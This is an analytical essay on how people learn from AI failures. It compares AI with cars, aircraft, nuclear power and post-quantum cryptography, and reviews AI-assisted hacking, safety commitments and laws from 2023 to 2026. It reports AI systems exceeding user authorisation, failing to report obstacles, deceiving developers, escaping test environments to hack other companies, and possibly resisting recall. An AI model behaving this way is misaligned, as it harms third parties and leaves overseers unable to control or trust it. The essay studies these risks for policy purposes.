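Narayanan and Kapoor think safety has been good for business in the self-driving car industry largely because everyone knows whose car it was when one hits somebody. Waymo, which introduced its cars cautiously, is ahead of its rivals. Cruise moved faster and lost its licence, and its owner decided to close it. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit after neglecting safety.

Social media developed differently from transport. Critics have blamed its recommendation systems, a kind of AI, for many social problems, but researchers still disagree about how much harm they do. Companies therefore had less reason to make the systems safer, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media.

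Investigators can often run an AI model again on the same input, an advantage they don't have with a crashed car. This shows what the system did, but not necessarily why. Rerunning the model is also little help when the harm comes from many small influences on many people. If teenagers become lonelier over ten years, for example, nobody can repeat those years without chatbots to see whether loneliness still increases.

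### Recalling a released model

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it faster than a carmaker can recall a car. In a recall, owners have to bring millions of vehicles to a garage, and many never do. In July 2025, X released an update to its chatbot Grok, which then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company took the chatbot offline within hours and later brought it back.

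Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. Epoch AI tested the possible consequences with GLM 5.3, whose weights anyone can download. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox web browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying fixes that Firefox's developers had written but that had not yet reached users.

This result supports both sides. It backs Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that governments can't keep such abilities scarce for long. But it also shows a weakness in resilience, because the AI used the repair to find the flaw, and everyone who had not yet installed the repair was vulnerable. The best response is probably to get repairs to users faster, which would help regardless of what governments decide about open models.

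The AI Futures Project expects companies' private models to become dangerous well before open ones do, and says it does not want to ban open models while leaving companies alone. If its forecast is right, governments could concentrate on the models that companies can still withdraw.

### Systems that act on their own aims

Unlike a car, an AI system with its own aims might try to avoid being recalled, and this would be the clearest difference from earlier technologies.

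Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but regard it as "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine a model from the inside, use other AI systems to check it, and limit what it can access. Banks already take a similar precaution against dishonest staff by not letting any employee open the vault alone.

Alexander and his colleagues agree that such controls are valuable while AI is roughly as capable as people, because they give people time to find something better. They doubt that the controls would hold against a much more capable system. They compare controlling such a system to defending against the Israeli intelligence service instead of an ordinary hacker, where a good password is no longer enough. Intelligence agencies lock their computers, but they also try hard not to hire enemy spies.

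The argument that AI systems must first be shown to work in small jobs also depends on companies waiting for that evidence. The AI Futures Project cites Grok as evidence that they may not, since its makers released a change to millions of people without finding out how Grok would behave. The incident is poor evidence of catastrophic risk, because it did little lasting damage and the company could fix it, but it does show that competition can lead a company to skip a test that is easy to run.

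The most relevant evidence comes from how AI agents behave when their developers lose track of them. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in 2026 that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. These agents did not escape permanently. The two sides still disagree about whether more capable agents could, and both are more confident than their evidence justifies.

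### Reach across all sectors

Electricity and computers also reached every industry, so wide use alone does not make AI unusual. Regulators handled electricity by writing separate rules for houses, factories and railways. Narayanan and Kapoor want to handle AI the same way, with several regulators who each know their own field.

This works well when each industry's problems are separate, but less well when many industries depend on one supplier. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, banks and hospitals on the same day. The company withdrew the update in little over an hour, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this danger, giving the example of one AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys people's data. They see it as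 a reason to prevent any company from becoming so dominant.

AI's dangers are also harder to list because it has so many uses. A regulator of lifts knows roughly how a lift can fail. The same AI model can write a poem, find a flaw in a bank's software and advise on a chemistry experiment, and no single industry's regulator is responsible for all of these uses. Rules for each industry are still necessary, but somebody also has to test the model itself.

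### Four technologies and the four conditions

Nuclear power is a useful comparison alongside cars and aircraft because its worst accidents were far larger. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer it to nuclear weapons as a comparison for AI accidents. They argue that countries raced to build weapons but not to run unsafe reactors, because a country with unsafe reactors mainly hurts itself. That is only partly true, since fallout can reach other countries. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union kept quiet until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later.

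People did learn from Chernobyl. International experts at first put most of the blame on the operators, but in 1992 they gave much more weight to flaws in the reactor's design. Engineers also modified the remaining reactors of that type. Much of the land nearby is still closed to residents, and nobody can say exactly how many later cancers the accident caused, because they can't be told apart from other cancers.

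The table applies the four conditions for learning from harm. AI has three rows because its dangers differ so much. "Thin" marks a rating that rests mainly on argument or on very few cases.

| Technology | Are the first harms survivable? | Do people notice them? | Can people find the cause? | Can people apply a fix in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Yes | Yes | Yes, after decades of dispute | Yes, though they were slow to do it |
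| Aircraft | Yes | Yes | Usually, though the Comet took two crashes | Usually, but not before the second 737 MAX crash |
| Nuclear power | Yes so far (thin, because there have been few large accidents) | Yes for accidents; poorly for later cancers | Yes, but Chernobyl's took years | Usually for reactors; not for contaminated land |
| AI: everyday mistakes | Yes | Usually, but not for slow social effects | Often; poorly where many influences combine | Yes if the company runs the model itself |
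| AI: deliberate misuse | Probably for hacking; uncertain for engineered diseases (thin) | Often, sometimes late | Sometimes (thin) | Uncertain, and harder once the weights are public (thin) |
| AI: loss of control | Possibly not (thin) | Uncertain if the system deceives people (thin) | Uncertain (thin) | Possibly not (thin) |

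## Warnings from AI systems and the responses to them, 2023 to 2026

Little had gone wrong with advanced AI by 2025, so people argued about its failures mostly from theory. Much more went wrong in 2026, so we can now check whether people get usable warnings about AI and act on them. Warnings usually came before any serious harm, and companies acted quickly on dangers they found in their own tests. Responses were slower when thousands of others had to install the fix, and slower still when it needed a new law. Everything that went wrong could be corrected, so these events are better evidence about hacking than about a permanent loss of control.

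### Two models that were good at hacking

By April 2026, Anthropic's tests had shown that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Instead of releasing the model to the public, the company first let selected organisations use it to repair their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

AI companies benefit when their products sound powerful, so a warning like this needs checking. That June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It could not tell how much the model helped with finding flaws in practice.

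On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Defenders therefore had a head start of about two months, and longer against anyone who could not get past the safeguards. Somebody will eventually publish the weights of a comparable model. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who drew up a list of research priorities after a conference in Singapore, estimate that open models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Counting from April, a comparable open model would appear between July 2026 and April 2027.

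OpenAI faced a similar choice with its Astra model. On 1 September it said that the model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would have access to its strongest abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reason to release products quickly but also to avoid a well-publicised disaster.

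### Far more flaws found than fixed

Holding a model back gives people time to fix software flaws, but they still have to make the repairs. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its AI has found. In November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. About 4% of these had been fixed in roughly seven months.

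VulnCheck's review was critical, and the true number of repairs may be higher, since maintainers can fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger. But at a rate of 217 repairs every seven months, fixing the rest would take about thirteen years.

Software repairs are slow because much of the work comes after the flaw is found. A maintainer, often a volunteer, has to reproduce the fault, decide how serious it is, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. Then everyone who uses the software has to install it. In March 2017 the makers of some widely used web software published a fix for a serious flaw. Equifax, an American credit agency, did not install it everywhere, and in May attackers used the flaw to steal the personal details of about 147 million people.

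AI has greatly increased the number of flaws in this queue. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that new models abruptly raised the number of flaws people found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that people had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, which implies about 1,400 exploited flaws, up from fewer than 700 in 2025.

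Whether people can apply a fix for a software flaw in time depends a lot on who has to apply it. A rich company can keep up, at least for a while. Microsoft repaired more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security. A volunteer who maintains a small program used by thousands of hospitals does not have Microsoft's staff.

### The rise in attacks from September

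Warnings about AI-assisted attacks came well before the attacks increased. On 22 June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a joint call to action (NSA, *News & Highlights*). In late August, AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic predicted in an open letter that attackers would use AI for increasingly complicated attacks in the coming months. They urged people to use "the defenders' window" while it lasted (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026).

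On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's article *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed models.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of break-ins in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. AI is the suspected cause of many of the October break-ins, though nobody has a reliable count. On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

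Organisations had about five months to prepare after Anthropic's announcement in April, but hardly any time after the August letter, because the rise began within weeks of it.

The British agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but of the same kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the ones it had seen. Organisations therefore already knew how to prevent the harm but had not acted, much as carmakers knew about seat belts in the 1950s. Better forecasts would not have helped them much. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues drew a similar lesson from the growth in misuse and malfunctions, and made resilience a separate research priority because prevention alone was not enough.

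### A model that failed its tests

The clearest case of a company acting on a warning about misalignment is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, the next month. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor at staying within what users had authorised and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

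These faults are small versions of what people fear most from misaligned AI, a system that exceeds its permissions and hides it. OpenAI noticed them before customers did and cancelled a planned release.

The repair was only partial. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than GPT-6 Astra, the earlier version on sale. But in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions in Codex that substantially reduce these omissions, but the instructions do not change whatever in the training produced them.

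Tests also tell people less when a model recognises them, which Bengio and colleagues found had become more common.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra delayed OpenAI from October to November. This shows that a company will accept a delay of about a month for safety. It is much weaker evidence of what the same company would do if the repair took a year and a rival was ready to sell.

### Agents that got out of their test environments

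In July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no one at OpenAI intended it. OpenAI admitted in a report on 26 August that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic has also disclosed that agents got out of a test environment and reached other systems.

People noticed these failures and reconstructed what had happened well enough to publish an account. That is better than the response to the first Comet crash, when engineers repaired the wrong thing. It is harder to say what the companies fixed, because outsiders cannot easily check how companies contain their tests.

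By mid-October the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month. A formal inquiry would therefore likely start about five months after the July break-in. Some lawyers argue that the Commission cannot act, because European law on AI exempts research.

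The dispute about research matters because the harm happened while developers were still testing their models, which reached other people's computers. Medicines, cars and aircraft mostly hurt people after they were sold or put into service, and safety rules developed around that point. The Wright brothers arranged their tests so that a mistake would hurt only themselves and their passenger. Releasing a model in stages, first to a few users and then to many, does not protect against a failure before the first stage.

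Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues say that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. If so, ignorance was not the main problem. For example, an engineer who knows how to isolate a test properly but has a tight deadline needs a manager who will move it.

### Encryption that was ready in time

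On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first and are keeping their methods secret. Three days earlier the NSA had urged the operators of national security systems to move faster to newer encryption.

American officials wrote that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The Record reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, after a briefing from the Americans, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Nobody has said publicly which algorithms have the weaknesses, and the companies gave no exact dates for their discoveries, so outsiders can't work out how long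 the response took.

The remedy already existed, because cryptographers had spent years preparing for a different danger.

Most secure websites rely on calculations that are easy in one direction and very hard in the other. Anyone can multiply 53 by 61 to get 3,233, but it takes a little longer to find the two factors of 3,233. If the number has more than six hundred digits, no ordinary computer using published methods can find its factors. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer, which uses the physics of very small particles to calculate, could find them efficiently if anyone built one large enough.

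Researchers began holding regular conferences on replacements in 2006. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American encryption standards, started its own project in 2015 and asked for proposals the following year. According to NIST (2024), it assessed 82 algorithms from 25 countries before it finished the first three standards on 13 August 2024.

*Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Chen, Jordan and colleagues, 2016) explained why NIST did not wait for a clearer sign. Experts disagreed about when a powerful quantum computer would exist, and some expected one within about 20 years. But the encryption then in use had taken almost 20 years to deploy widely. The report concluded that, whatever the date, "we must begin now to prepare". In terms of the window for response, *R* was so long that even a distant danger justified starting immediately.

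The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca put this reasoning into a short rule. Let *x* be the number of years that information has to stay secret, *y* the number of years it will take to switch to new encryption, and *z* the number of years until somebody can break the old kind. People have started too late if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 20 years and needs five years to switch to new encryption. A thief could copy an encrypted record just before the switch, so the hospital is safe only if nobody can break the old encryption for 25 years. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026). New encryption cannot protect messages that have already been copied, just as a ban on asbestos could not help builders who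 had already inhaled it.

The new standards were suited to a threat from AI partly because NIST had asked for encryption that would resist ordinary computers as well as quantum ones. They also rest on different mathematical problems from the old standards. Anthropic and OpenAI write that the new standards do not share the weaknesses the two companies found.

NIST's requirement also led cryptographers to spend years attacking the candidates with ordinary computers. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke a promising candidate called SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. Chen and colleagues had written in 2016 that methods of its kind had not been analyzed enough to inspire much confidence.

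NIST (2016) also stressed that organisations should be able to replace one algorithm with another, which cryptographers call "crypto agility". An organisation that can change its encryption easily does not need to predict what will break it. Collingridge had given similar advice about power stations.

AI has also found problems in the new cryptography. In July 2026, Mythos Preview and one researcher significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate for a further standard, in 60 hours and for about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Luck also helped, as HAWK was not yet in use and no one lost anything.

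On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum-computer attack on the mathematics behind two of NIST's three finished standards. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, says the attack weakens that mathematics only slightly. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that it does not break the standards. Anthropic still said it was "somewhat less confident" in the standards over the long run.

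The preparations were good, but they had a gap that a slightly different discovery would have exposed. If AI had found a practical attack on those two standards, the third would still have protected digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, but there would have been no finished standard left for encrypting messages. NIST chose a backup for encryption in 2025 and expected to finish it in 2027.

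Nolan (2026), in *‘This isn’t over’*, quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, as saying history might record that "what we were really preparing for was post-AI cryptography". NIST's early start saved most of a decade, because if it had begun in December 2026 and worked at the same pace, the standards would not have been ready until about 2035.

The switch to post-quantum cryptography is far from complete. An executive order had already moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, and on 1 October the NSA announced further measures under an order on advanced attacks (NSA, *News & Highlights*). After the December warning, Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch to the first half of 2027. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), made with OpenAI and six other large technology companies, backed a faster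 move everywhere. *Why AI Could Threaten Encryption Before Quantum Computing* (Alspach, 2026) says many organisations may still need several years, and the NSA warns that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later.

Cryptography offers a strong case for early preparation, but preparing was easier there than it is for AI. Cryptographers were wrong about what would threaten existing cryptographic systems first, but they knew which systems were at risk and could build replacements and safely test them by attacking them. Nobody has an equivalent replacement ready for an AI system that escapes control.

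### The evidence dilemma and promises to act on a signal

NIST could justify starting early because new encryption would be useful whenever the danger came. Many AI policies lack this advantage, so policymakers face the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for proof that may come too late. Bengio and colleagues say the dilemma arises because AI systems rapidly become more capable, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess.

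One way to ease the dilemma is to choose the response now and let later evidence decide whether to use it. Several AI companies have made promises of this kind, which typically work as follows:

1. The company names an ability that would be dangerous, such as helping a beginner to make a biological weapon.
2. It chooses tests that should show when a model is getting close to that ability.
3. It lists the safeguards it will need by then, such as better protection against theft.
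4. It tests its models at regular intervals.
5. If a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, the company holds it back.

Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety policy in September 2023. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated one, according to Bengio and colleagues. OpenAI was applying its own policy when it restricted Astra's hacking abilities.

The threshold has to be lower than the point of danger. Suppose a company tests every three months, the interval Anthropic first promised, and needs six months to build its safeguards. If a model crosses the threshold the day after a test, the company would find out three months later and then need six more months to build the safeguards. Unless it is willing to stop development while it catches up, it has to set the threshold low enough that models reach it at least nine months before they become dangerous.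 Anthropic later lengthened its interval to about six months, which would increase the required lead time to a year.

Bengio and colleagues also report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models might help a novice develop a biological weapon, though nobody had shown that they could. American drug regulators have taken the same approach to new medicines since 1938, restricting them until they are shown to be safe.

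Each AI company sets its own safety thresholds, judges its own test results and can revise its commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable, since holding back alone may achieve little, but it means the least careful company can lead the others to weaken their commitments. These commitments work best when the law prevents companies from abandoning them.

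### Laws in force and bills before Congress

California passed the first American law on catastrophic AI risk in 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. This threshold is easy to check, but a developer with better methods might build a dangerous model without reaching it. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

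Most of the incidents that count involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. The main exception is when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a much higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injured nobody might not count. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. OpenAI and Anthropic were together taking in revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, or about $1 million every five minutes.

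The European Union's AI Act has larger penalties. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit would be €1.5 billion.

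In December 2026 the three main AI proposals before members of Congress were Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which had one Republican backer. None was law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

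The table lists each rule's main provisions by when they take effect. "On a warning" means after a test result or other sign of danger, but before serious harm.

| Rule | Before any sign of danger | On a warning | After harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company promises (mostly voluntary) | Regular tests | Extra safeguards, or the company holds the model back | — |
| California's law (in force) | Large developers publish a safety plan and follow it | Developers report some kinds of deception by a model | Developers report incidents |
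| EU AI Act (in force) | Developers assess and reduce serious risks | The Commission can evaluate a model and restrict its sale | Developers report serious incidents, and the Commission can fine them for breaking the rules |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | The government can block a dangerous model | — |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Advanced models need approval before release | The government can block a dangerous model | — |
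| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and the government can limit how fast abilities grow | The government can block a dangerous model | Developers are liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people |

The MONITOR Act is closest to American drug law, since it would require a company to get approval before release. That requirement would have covered GPT-6.1 Astra if OpenAI had tried to sell it. It probably would not have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face if the model involved was not yet due for release. Evaluators inside the company might have stopped it, at least if they had the authority to interrupt a test.

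The SAFE AI Act's limit on the growth of abilities resembles the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. But most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in the middle of 2028. Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if developers do not slow down, so on his view the law could easily take effect too late. A sceptic who expects AI to spread over decades would think 18 months a reasonable time to set up a competent agency.

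American safety bills have tended to pass after a disaster or a scandal. A drug bill introduced in 1933 passed only after the elixir poisonings of 1937, and Congress passed car safety legislation only after General Motors hired detectives to investigate Ralph Nader. Passing one of these bills before AI causes a catastrophe would be unusual for Congress.

### Whether the feedback loop works

People who trust trial and error can fairly say that 2026 went much as they expected. AI's hacking ability grew in measurable steps, and AI caused problems for hospitals and banks without first causing a catastrophe. Christiano argued in 2022 that people would see an AI do something slightly less impressive before they had one that could destroy them, and so far he has been right.

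But someone who thinks that learning works only for survivable failures would have predicted the same year. A failure that nobody survives will never appear in anybody's list of incidents. Getting through the year is therefore only weak evidence. Suppose a person is evenly split between the view that an AI takeover cannot happen and the view that it has a 10% chance of happening each year. After a year without one, they should put the chance that the dangerous view is right at

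(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%.

A whole year of safety has moved them by three percentage points.

Most of these responses might be too slow in a worse case, when people could have less time to act. Companies could hold back a model before release without delay. OpenAI took about a month longer than planned to release a better model. European regulators will have needed about five months to open an investigation, organisations failed to improve their defences in a similar time, and thousands of repairs may take years. These delays were tolerable because people could still recover. If a loss of control left only weeks to act, the companies' own decisions would be the only one of these responses fast enough, and they are also the one outsiders have the least power to check.

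Learning should also stop the same kind of failure from happening twice. Agents got out of test environments at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Singapore group thinks developers could have prevented many of the recent incidents with methods they already had. The situation looks more like the months between the two 737 MAX crashes, when the FAA had the information it needed but misjudged the urgency, than like a problem that only more experience could solve.

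The two readings may each be right about a different danger. For hacking, people get warnings, and the main obstacle is installing the repairs. For loss of control, the July break-in is the best evidence so far, and it is worrying. It was a small-scale case, and it happened to a company that was looking for such behaviour but still reacted late.
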